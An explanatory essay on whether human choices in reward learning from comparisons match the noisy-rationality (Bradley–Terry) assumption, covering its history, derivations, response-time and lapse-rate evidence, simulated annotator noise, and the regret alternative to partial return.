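# Do human preferences follow the noisy-rationality assumption of preference models?

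## What preference models assume about human choices

A preference model is a formula that gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another. Engineers use these models to train AI systems on goals that they cannot write down directly, such as a backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful answer to a question. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, and an algorithm infers from their choices a reward function, a rule that scores each step of behaviour by how good it is by the person's standards. The system then learns to maximise that reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of large language models use it widely.

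Inferring rewards from choices requires an assumption about how people choose, because people make mistakes. Someone who picks the worse of two video clips may have misjudged them, looked away or pressed the wrong key, and the algorithm has to give that choice some weight. The usual assumption, noisy rationality, is that people choose the better option more often, with a probability that depends only on the difference in value. Many researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. For choices between two options, it takes the form of the Bradley–Terry model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found it in nearly all the influential recent work on learning rewards from comparisons of behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents it as the standard design.

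### From comparisons to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, established the version of the procedure that most later work copies. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent attempting it. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded a preference as 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, and a tie as one half for each. They excluded pairs that a contractor could not compare.

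The reward function in this set-up is a neural network. Its input is one step of behaviour (what the agent observed and what it did) and its output is a number. Adding up the numbers over a segment gives the segment's partial return. The preference model turns two partial returns into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

R(A) and R(B) are the partial returns of segments A and B, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as the difference in returns grows. The curve is the logistic function, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two returns are equal. Christiano and colleagues wrote the same probability, with β = 1, as exp R(A) divided by the sum of exp R(A) and exp R(B). Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A) gives the version above.

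To fit the reward function, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time so that its probabilities agree better with the recorded choices. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices people made. If the network scores A two units above B, for example, the model gives A a probability of 88%. The loss for that pair is about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if the person chose B. Knox and colleagues note that minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences.

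Each choice moves the reward gap in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the rejected option. In the example, a choice of B therefore moves the gap about seven times as much as a choice of A. If a person picks the wrong option by accident on an easy pair, that choice counts as strong evidence unless the preference model makes some allowance for such mistakes.

While the agent practised against the current reward estimate, Christiano and colleagues sent new pairs of segments of its behaviour to contractors for comparison and kept refitting the reward network to all the answers so far. For simulated robotics tasks, they trained agents on 700 human comparisons.

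With language models, annotators compare answers instead of segments. An annotator, a person paid or asked to compare options for training data, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward function is typically a pretrained language model in which engineers have replaced the final, word-predicting layer with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the resulting formula and loss, which match the ones above except that each answer gets one score instead of a sum over steps. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that because a single network scores every combination of prompt and answer, it can also predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared.

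### Gaps, mistakes and the scale of the reward

| Difference R(A) − R(B) | Chance of choosing A at β = 1 | Chance of choosing A at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

At β = 1, the model predicts that people choose at random between options of equal value. They pick the worse option about a quarter of the time when the values differ by 1, about one time in eight when they differ by 2, and about one time in 150 when they differ by 5. At β = 0, every choice is random whatever the difference, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list this smooth transition from random to perfect choice as one of the model's attractions.

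The two right-hand columns also show why comparisons cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. A gap of 1 at β = 2 gives the same 88% as a gap of 2 at β = 1. The formula contains only the product of β and the gap, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set β to 1 and leave the scale of the reward free. Knox and colleagues do so, but note that β would matter separately if the training loss had other terms that depended on the size of the reward. With β at 1, one unit of reward is in effect the gap at which people choose the lower-reward option 27% of the time. Careful and careless annotators who share the same values will therefore produce reward functions of different scales.

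The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to both totals doesn't change the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized their learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread.

Preference models infer the relative size of the gaps in value between options from how often people choose the worse one. If 73 people in 100 choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 1. If 88 in 100 choose A over C, the gap is about 2, which puts C about as far below B as B is below A. In practice few pairs come up more than once, so the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs, but the principle is the same. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show only that the chosen option is worth at least as much as the other, and the size of the gap would have to come from another source. The fitted gaps therefore depend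 on the assumption about mistakes. If real mistakes follow a different curve, the gaps can be wrong even where the ranking is right.

### From handwriting specimens to reward models

Psychologists were using inconsistency in people's judgments as a way to measure things by the 1920s. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He observed that a person who judges the same pair several times does not always give the same answer. He concluded that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, and that on any one occasion the observer prefers the specimen that produces the stronger reaction. He spaced his scale so that the reactions to each specimen followed a normal distribution, and he took the most common reaction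 as the specimen's value.

Thurstone's full law has more parameters than the modern formula. It includes the scale values of the two specimens, the spread of reactions to each, and the correlation between the two reactions. He simplified it in stages. The last, Case V, which he recommended only for "rather coarse scaling", assumes equal spreads and zero correlation, so the proportion of judgements favouring one specimen depends only on the difference in scale values. The origin of his scale was arbitrary and its unit was the spread of the reactions. Reward learning today has the same freedom in setting the origin and unit of its scale.

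In *Three Psychophysical Laws* Thurstone also warned that his proportions were not proportions of correct judgements, because there was no external standard of correctness. The same warning applies to reward learning, where a "mistake" means choosing the option with the lower reward under the person's own reward function, which nobody observes directly.

The logistic version has a separate origin. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a paper on chess tournament ratings that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in the late 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In their form, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential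 of a score turns this into the logistic formula.

Luce (1959) derived the same rule from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not change when other options are added or removed. Psychologists now call this assumption Luce's choice axiom. If it holds, each option has a fixed strength, and people choose from any set with probabilities proportional to those strengths. With two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

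Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry, Luce's rule and the Elo ratings of chess players as precedents, and they compared a difference in predicted reward to a difference in Elo points. Earlier users of the model mostly fitted one free number to each item in a list, such as players, wines or essays. In the 2017 paper, the score of a clip is instead the sum of rewards over its steps, so the model describes how people add up value over time as well as how they choose between items. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged part of this in a footnote, where they noted that without discounting, the formula describes a person who does not care when in the clip things happen.

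### Why this curve and not another

The older of the two usual justifications for the logistic form keeps Thurstone's account of choice but changes the noise distribution. A person perceives the value of A as R(A) plus random noise, perceives B in the same way, and picks whichever looks better. Thurstone's model assumes the noise is normally distributed. The logistic form follows if the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, because the difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution. A narrower Gumbel curve corresponds to a higher β.

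Hamilton and colleagues report an argument by Thompson and Singh (1967) about the shape of this noise. Thompson and Singh supposed that a sensation arises from many small stimuli. Its distribution tends towards the normal if the sensation is the average of those stimuli, and towards the Gumbel, for most familiar kinds of stimuli, if it is the strongest of them. The choice matters little in practice, because the normal and logistic models usually give very similar results once fitted. Both models also make a stronger assumption, that the noise has the same distribution for every option, so it doesn't spread more widely for confusing options or shift upward for flattering ones.

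Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule without a model of perception. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best. They assume that the reward of a person's choice falls short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions over the options satisfy that condition. They use the principle of maximum entropy to select the most spread-out one, because any other would build in information that the modeller does not have. A standard theorem shows that this distribution gives each option a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's reward and β is the single value that produces the shortfall ε. β approaches infinity as the shortfall approaches zero, equals zero when the shortfall is that of someone choosing at random,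 and is negative when the shortfall is larger, which describes a person who tends to pick worse options.

This derivation establishes less than it seems to for choices between two options. The two probabilities must add up to 1 and yield a given average reward, and these conditions determine them completely, so the entropy principle adds nothing. With a reward gap of 2, an average shortfall of 0.24 means 12% mistakes under any theory. The logistic curve appears only once the modeller applies the same β to every pair, and satisficing gives no reason to do that. A person with a fixed tolerance of 0.24 would err 24% of the time at a gap of 1 and about 5% of the time at a gap of 5. With β fixed at 1, the figures are 27% and 0.7%. Both kinds of person make fewer mistakes as the gap grows, but the error rate falls much faster when β is fixed.

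Another maximum-entropy argument, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to Henery (1986) and Joe (1988), does apply to pairs. Spreading the probabilities as evenly as possible over all the comparisons in a dataset, while keeping each item's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, gives the Bradley–Terry model with one score per item. This is a good reason to use the model as a cautious summary of which items beat which, but a weaker reason to think it describes how people choose. Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy had much application to choice.

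### Five claims in one formula

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. The formula combines at least five assumptions about people, and each can fail while the others hold.

Preference models assume that people compare segments by total reward, the sum of what an agent collects within each segment. A person might instead judge how well the agent decided, as in the regret model that Knox and colleagues propose, and still make mistakes that follow the logistic curve exactly. For language models the assumption is looser, because the score belongs to the answer as a whole and nobody has to specify which rewards it sums.

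The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between the two options and falls towards zero as the gap grows. A gap of 2 produces 12% mistakes whether both answers are excellent or both are dreadful, and whether they take a minute or an hour to check. Thurstone's general law allowed the chance of a mistake to depend on more than the gap. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the version with uncorrelated noise, which divides the gap by the combined spread of the two options, so that people make more mistakes when an option is hard to judge. Someone who occasionally answers without looking will also make mistakes however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance of a random answer to their own model.

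Preference models assume that each option has a single score, which doesn't depend on the other options available. Fang and colleagues calculate that ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has to produce all 45 from nine independent scores. It can do so because the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, then under the model they must prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time. A person who likes an answer more when it appears next to a clumsy one does not have a single score for it, even if that person makes few mistakes in any given pair.

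Preference models assume that mistakes favour neither option. Once the two values are fixed, the position of a clip on the screen or the confident tone of an answer must not affect the choice, and options of equal value must be chosen equally often. An annotator who habitually picks the left-hand clip violates this assumption. The annotator's mistakes could still become rarer as the gap in value grows, and the underlying scores could be stable, but the formula would need an extra term for the habit.

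Preference models assume that one scale fits everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this formally as the existence of one reward function behind every choice in the data, and the usual fit also applies a single β to all annotators. Thurstone built his law for one observer judging many times, and thought it safe to extend to a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Suppose that half of the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half prefer B just as strongly. Even if each annotator fits the other four claims exactly, the pooled choices come out at 50% and the fitted gap is zero, as they would if everyone found the two options equally good.

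## Whether mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows

Preference models assume that people make fewer mistakes as the gap in value between two options grows, and almost none once the gap is large. A fitted reward function is a poor measure of the gap for testing this, because its gaps are estimated from how often people agree, so agreement will always rise with the fitted gap. Fitting the scores on some pairs and predicting the choices on others is a fairer test, but a model can rank the options correctly and predict most of the held-out choices while still being wrong about how the error rate changes with the gap. The best tests measure the gap independently of people's choices, using an amount of money, a number of dots or the points in a game, for example.

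### Gambles and clouds of dots

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, offered gambles for money to ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Each subject started a session with one dollar. The experimenters showed him a hand of poker dice, told him the odds of beating it and named a prize, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07 over the experiment. He could refuse the gamble or roll five dice, winning the prize if he beat the hand and losing five cents if he did not.

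Mosteller and Nogee offered subjects the same gambles repeatedly. For a given hand, they recorded how often a subject accepted at each prize. Following Thurstone, they defined his point of indifference as the prize he accepted half the time. Acceptance rose gradually with the prize instead of jumping from never to always, and they argued that this gradual rise is the rule. One undergraduate behaved so erratically that they could not fit a curve to his choices.

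People chose more consistently when the prize was further from their point of indifference. This result doesn't depend on a fitted scale, because a bigger prize at the same odds is better for anyone who wants money. It is harder to tell whether the curve is logistic, because that depends on how much more a prize of 20 cents is worth than a prize of 10, and Mosteller and Nogee worked out those values from the same choices. They tested the values by predicting which new, more complicated gambles each subject would accept. According to Moscati, they judged these predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though right in their general direction.

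People comparing quantities also make fewer mistakes as the difference grows, but their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two quantities. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, review experiments in which people see two clouds of dots and judge, without counting, which has more. The difference that people need for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of dots. In the model that Khaw and colleagues use to explain this, a cloud of n dots produces a mental impression that varies from one occasion to the next around the logarithm of n, with the same spread ν for every n. The person picks the cloud with the stronger impression, which gives

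P(second cloud judged larger) = Φ( log(n₂/n₁) / (√2 ν) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape close to the logistic one. With ν = 0.2, a person would be right 74% of the time about 10 dots against 12, and equally often about 100 against 120, but only 53% of the time about 100 against 102.

The usual preference model can fit this pattern if value follows a logarithmic scale, because log(n₂/n₁) is the difference between two logarithms. For language models, each answer has a single score, which can be logarithmic. A partial return is less flexible because it is the sum of the rewards of individual steps. If people perceive totals logarithmically, they will tell 5 from 3 much more easily than 105 from 103, but the usual formula predicts 12% mistakes for both. Changing the rewards of individual steps will not generally fix this, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the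 logarithms.

Khaw and colleagues apply the same account to gambles whose payoffs people read as exact figures. They cite an experiment by Garcia and colleagues in which people with a less precise sense of number also chose more randomly between gambles. In another experiment, Frydman and Jin made people's choices less random by narrowing the range of payoffs used in the session. The same person's rationality coefficient β can therefore change with the range of options, so an estimate from a widely varied set of pairs may be too low for a set that varies less.

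A third experiment they cite, by Drugowitsch and colleagues, is closer to judging a clip. People averaged each of two sequences of stimuli and compared the averages. Most of the randomness in their answers came from combining the stimuli, and less from perceiving each one or reporting the result. Someone who judges a clip by its total reward has to combine its steps in a similar way. Longer clips may therefore produce more mistakes than short ones even when the gap is the same, which the usual formula rules out.

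### Slow answers on close pairs

Psychologists have a model of the decision process that produces the logistic curve and also predicts how long people take. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence about two options until there is enough of it to decide. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, with random jitter of size s. The person chooses A if the total reaches +a and B if it reaches −a. The chance of choosing A is

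P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The proof uses the quantity exp(−2vx/s²), where x is the running total. Its expected value is 1 at every moment, because the drift and the jitter change it by equal amounts in opposite directions. The expected value is therefore also 1 at the moment of decision, when x is either a or −a. This gives P·exp(−2av/s²) + (1 − P)·exp(2av/s²) = 1, and solving for P gives the formula.

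If the drift is proportional to the difference in value, so that v = c[R(A) − R(B)], the result is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2ac/s². This further justifies the logistic form and relates β to things that an employer of annotators can influence. An annotator who decides on half as much evidence because of time pressure has half the β. The average time to decide between options of equal value is a²/s², so that annotator also makes such decisions in a quarter of the time.

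For other pairs, the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av/s²), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The table uses a = 1, s = 1 and c = ½, so β = 1.

| Difference R(A) − R(B) | Mistakes | Average decision time (tie = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.25 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 8, because a hundred answers would probably contain at most one mistake in either case. But the average decision time falls by more than a third from the smaller gap to the larger. Response times therefore add the most information when the gap is large and choices add the least. They also make it simple to estimate the drift. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is v/a.

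This estimate depends on the diffusion model being right and on a clean measure of decision time. Recorded response times also include the time spent reading the options and pressing a key. Careless answers are another problem, because someone who clicks without looking answers quickly and at random, and an algorithm that treats faster answers as stronger preferences will give those answers extra weight.

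*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that earlier methods for linear bandits, choice problems in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its known features, needed substantially less data when they used response times as well as choices. It also develops a training loss in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume less about timing. Because some annotators are faster than others and some tasks take longer, they use only the ranking of response times from fastest to slowest within a group, such as one annotator's answers.

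Their method sorts the comparisons in each group from the fastest answer to the slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. The comparison answered in 1.2 seconds should have a larger gap in reward between its two options than the one answered in 2.3 seconds. They add a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, which trains the model to give the chosen option in every real comparison a higher reward than the rejected one. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Luce's choice rule from single choices to rankings, gives the probability of a ranking. The comparison with the largest gap is the most likely to come first, and the same rule then picks the second from those that remain. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

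Kaufmann and colleagues first tested training with response times on simulated people who made mistakes about 8% of the time. The method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. It did notably worse when they shuffled the response times, so the gain came from the information in those times. The researchers had built the simulated people to answer faster when the difference in value was larger, so the test cannot show whether human annotators do the same.

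In MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have obscured the relationship, because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the answers in several categories and give reasons, which lengthened the recorded times. Reading time is probably a problem too, since long answers take a while to read even when one is plainly better.

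### How strongly people prefer one text to another

The crowdworkers also said whether each preference was clear or slight, and four of them judged each pair, which gives two more ways to estimate the difference in value. Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same ranking method to both and used RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, to compare the results with those of Bradley–Terry training. Ranking by stated strength raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking by agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs.

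If noisy rationality holds, unanimous agreement among annotators should be a fair sign of a large gap in value. If four annotators share the same reward function and have a β of 1, the chance that they all choose the same answer is 12.5% at a gap of 0, 29% at a gap of 1, 60% at a gap of 2 and 97% at a gap of 5. But agreement is itself a count of choices, so relying on it alone would be circular, as it is with fitted gaps. The improvement on a separate benchmark is better evidence, because pairs with more agreement carried information that helped on other comparisons. It doesn't establish the shape of the error curve, and annotators with different values can disagree about a pair even when each of them has a strong preference.

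The weak result for stated strength may reflect the way people use rating scales. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores, since one person's "clearly better" can be another's "slightly better". Kaufmann and colleagues mention a second problem: MultiPref's labels for clear and slight preferences were unbalanced, which limited how many pairs they could rank against each other.

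Developers have nevertheless used ratings of preference strength in training, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. They usually subtract a margin from the predicted gap between the two scores before calculating the loss, with larger margins for stronger preferences. When the person's choice agrees with a predicted gap of 2, the loss is normally 0.13. A margin of 2 raises it to 0.69, the same as for a 50–50 prediction, so training keeps widening the gap. Chittepu and colleagues propose obtaining the margins by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, instead of having them rate each preference on a scale.

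They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In one version, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of two. It correctly predicted about 8 percentage points more of the held-out preferences than the nearest alternative, but it gained accuracy on weak preferences while losing it on strong ones. In another version, which drew pairs of preferences at random, strong preferences appeared more often. It was less accurate overall, but the sizes of its predicted gaps were closer to the real ones.

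This makes it hard to treat a reward model's accuracy at different gap sizes as evidence about people. Low accuracy on close pairs could mean that annotators made more mistakes there, or only that training gave those pairs little weight. In UltraFeedback, low accuracy cannot reflect human mistakes, because both the gaps and the preferences come from scores given by language models.

### Mistakes on easy pairs

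People can press the wrong key, misread a question or stop paying attention on any pair, however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips with their 10% chance of a random answer. Psychologists call the share of random answers the lapse rate. If ε is the constant error rate and P is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, the new probability is

P′(A preferred to B) = (1 − ε)P + ε/2

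Half of the random answers happen to be right, so with ε = 0.1 the share of mistakes never falls below 5%. The next table shows how much difference this makes at β = 1. It includes the contribution to the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, of a contradictory label, which is one that favours the option with the lower reward.

| True gap | Mistakes, ε = 0 | Mistakes, ε = 0.1 | Cost of a contradictory label, ε = 0 | Cost of a contradictory label, ε = 0.1 | Gap inferred from the ε = 0.1 choices by a model without ε |
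|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 5.01 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 8.00 | 2.99 | 2.94 |

At a gap of 8, a single contradictory label adds 8.0 nats to the loss without the extra term and 3.0 with it. The term reduces the label's effect on training by a larger factor. The gradient pushing the predicted gap down falls from almost 1, its maximum, to 0.006, because under the model the label is almost certainly a slip. At a gap of 2, where an ordinary misjudgement is more plausible, the gradient falls only from 0.88 to 0.60.

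The last column shows the effect of annotators' slips on a model that makes no allowance for them. True gaps of 5 and 8 both produce a little over 5% mistakes, so the model infers gaps of 2.82 and 2.94. It still ranks the options correctly, but the inferred gaps barely distinguish a serious fault from a disastrous one. An agent needs that distinction to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely modest gain.

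With the extra term, if the network is confidently wrong about a pair, correct answers from annotators are treated as slips and barely change the prediction. If ε is too high, errors from early in training can therefore persist.

Knox and colleagues tested whether adding the constant error rate, ε, improved predictions of human choices. Their subjects first learned the rules of a delivery game, in which they drove a vehicle around a grid and lost points for fuel and collisions, and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers therefore knew the reward function that subjects were supposed to apply. In their appendix, they fitted three models to 1,812 preferences, with and without ε, and measured the loss on held-out choices. With or without ε, the loss was 0.620 for partial return, 0.573 for regret and 0.548 for a more flexible formula that includes both as special cases. They had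 tried three starting values for ε and called the result surprising.

The study's result applies to carefully screened annotators and is little evidence about unscreened ones. Of 143 people, the researchers removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test. They then removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that did not, which left 50. The penalty for hitting a sheep was so large that the researchers took this choice as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. But it is also a mistake on a pair with a large difference in value, which is the kind of mistake that the constant error rate ε describes. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time would have a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake in ten forced choices. The filter therefore removed many of the people likely to show a constant error rate before the researchers tried to measure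 it.

A poor measure of value can also make slips harder to detect. If people care about something the model leaves out, they will appear to make mistakes at gaps of every size, and the fit will lower β to account for them. A low β already predicts many mistakes at moderate gaps, which leaves fewer for ε to explain. Even the flexible formula gave people's choices a geometric mean probability of only 58%, so this effect could have been considerable.

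### Ties, skipped pairs and other simulated mistakes

Researchers can study how each kind of mistake affects learning by simulating annotators whose reward function they know. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, with two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks for simulated robots. One simulated annotator is a perfect judge that always prefers the segment with the higher return, and each of the others differs from it in one way.

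| Simulated annotator | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry curve | β = 1 |
| Careless | Finds the better segment, then reverses the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold δ | δ adapts to the agent |
| Tie-giving | Calls the segments equal if their returns differ by less than δ | δ adapts to the agent |
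| Short-sighted | Multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step segment by γ^(H−t) before adding up | γ = 0.9 |

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer 10% of questions at random, which makes about 5% of all answers wrong. The careless annotator makes twice as many mistakes, because it reverses 10% of its answers and every reversed answer here is wrong. Reversing 10% of answers is therefore equivalent to answering 20% of questions at random.

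The threshold δ is (H/T) × R × 0.1, where H is the length of a segment, T is the length of a full episode and R is the agent's current average return. This is a tenth of the agent's average return over a segment of that length, so the threshold rises as the agent improves, and a segment good enough to get an answer early in training may not get one later. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same rule for its annotator that can declare ties.

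The short-sighted annotator makes no random mistakes, but it gives too much weight to later rewards when adding them up. In the walking tasks, where segments had 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries less than a hundredth of the last step's weight. Because this annotator always answers the same question the same way, repeating questions can reveal random mistakes but not this error.

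Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the one by Christiano and colleagues, and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and tie-giving annotators. They often did poorly with the noisy and careless ones, which give wrong answers, even though the noisy annotator's mistakes follow the formula that the algorithms assume. Noisy answers carry less information, so an algorithm needs more of them to learn the same reward function, even if it models the mistakes correctly.

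On the harder of the walking tasks, with a four-legged robot, agents learned more from the annotators who skipped pairs or declared ties than from the perfect one. A likely reason is that Bradley–Terry training can infer that a gap is small only if annotators sometimes make mistakes. A perfect annotator never does, which also violates noisy rationality. Every answer it gives about a nearly equal pair trains the network to widen the gap between the two predicted returns, while a tie trains the network to bring them together. For close pairs, declaring a tie can be more useful than choosing correctly.

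Ties are also common among the pairs that are most useful for an algorithm to ask about. On the same task, PEBBLE learned best when it chose pairs for which its reward model was least certain, even though the tie-giving annotator called more of those pairs equal. If noisy rationality holds, people forced to choose would also make most of their mistakes on such pairs. An algorithm that selects its own questions therefore tends to collect data where human answers are least reliable, and collects less data on easy pairs, where a constant error rate would be noticeable.

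Many training methods still discard ties. Kaufmann and colleagues discard them too, but note that ties could be used as evidence of a small difference in value. The standard formula gives no probability to a tie, so methods that keep ties usually follow Christiano and colleagues and count each one as half a vote for each option.

### Training on answers that may be wrong

Label smoothing is a common defence against wrong answers. One version records each choice as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Lee and colleagues, who credit it to Christiano and colleagues, tried it with PEBBLE on the two-legged walking task, using 500 answers from the careless annotator. Across five runs, the gains were marginal.

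Smoothing and the constant error rate both imply that the model should be at most 95% sure of a preference. But at a predicted gap of 8, a label that contradicts the prediction adds 7.6 nats to the loss under smoothing and only 3.0 under the constant error rate with ε = 0.1. The gradient that reduces the gap is 0.95 under smoothing and 0.006 under the constant error rate, so even with smoothing, a mistaken label reduces the gap nearly as much as it would without smoothing. Smoothing also makes correct labels reduce the gap once it exceeds 2.94.

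Suppose the true gap is 8 and 5% of the labels are slips. With enough data, a model with the right constant error rate recovers the gap of 8. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training converges to 2.94, and smoothing lowers the estimate to 2.25, even further from the truth. Smoothing can still help when data are scarce, because it reduces overfitting by stopping the network from becoming extremely confident after a handful of answers, but it doesn't describe how people make mistakes.

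Newer methods that resist noisy labels may owe part of their gain to fitting every label less closely, rather than to a better account of human mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues found that three passes of Bradley–Terry training over MultiPref gave better results than two on RewardBench 2 but worse results on held-out pairs from MultiPref, a sign that the network had begun to fit peculiarities of individual labels. They then trained a version of their own method on random rankings, which contained no information about the strength of any preference. This version still beat three passes of ordinary training on the held-out pairs, but it had no advantage on RewardBench 2, where only informative rankings helped. Separating the two sources of gain requires a comparison with random rankings or shuffled response times.

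## Whether people compare total reward or the quality of decisions

The total reward in a clip may not reflect how well an agent is doing. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward, or partial return, of −2, so the usual preference model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer.

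Knox and colleagues use a similar pair of clips to argue that partial return is the wrong quantity. It doesn't account for how good the agent's position is at the start and end of a clip, and it gives credit for luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a good decision whenever the ticket wins. They propose that people instead compare clips by regret, or how much the decisions in a clip lower the expected total reward compared with the best possible decisions.

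### Calculating regret

The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it always makes the best possible decision. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and makes the best decisions afterwards. The difference, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the advantage of the action. Despite the name, it is never positive: it is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Regret adds up these shortfalls over the steps of a segment, with the sign reversed:

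regret(A) = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

A segment that consists only of best actions has a regret of zero, and every other segment has a positive regret.

The sum is simpler when every action has a predictable result. Q*(s, a) is then the reward for the step plus the optimal value of the next state. The value of each state in the middle of the segment enters the sum twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. That leaves

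regret(A) = V*(start) − R(A) − V*(end)

where R(A) is the partial return. If both clips in the example start five steps from the goal, V*(start) is −5. After two steps towards the goal, V*(end) is −3 and the regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. After two steps away, V*(end) is −7 and the regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4.

The regret model keeps the logistic curve and changes only the quantity that goes into it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

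At β = 1, people should choose the clip in which the agent approaches the goal 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car travelling at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. They give no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash has a reward of −100.

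| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Optimal value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

If people compare partial returns with β = 1, they should prefer the car heading for the wall 99.3% of the time, but almost never if they compare regret.

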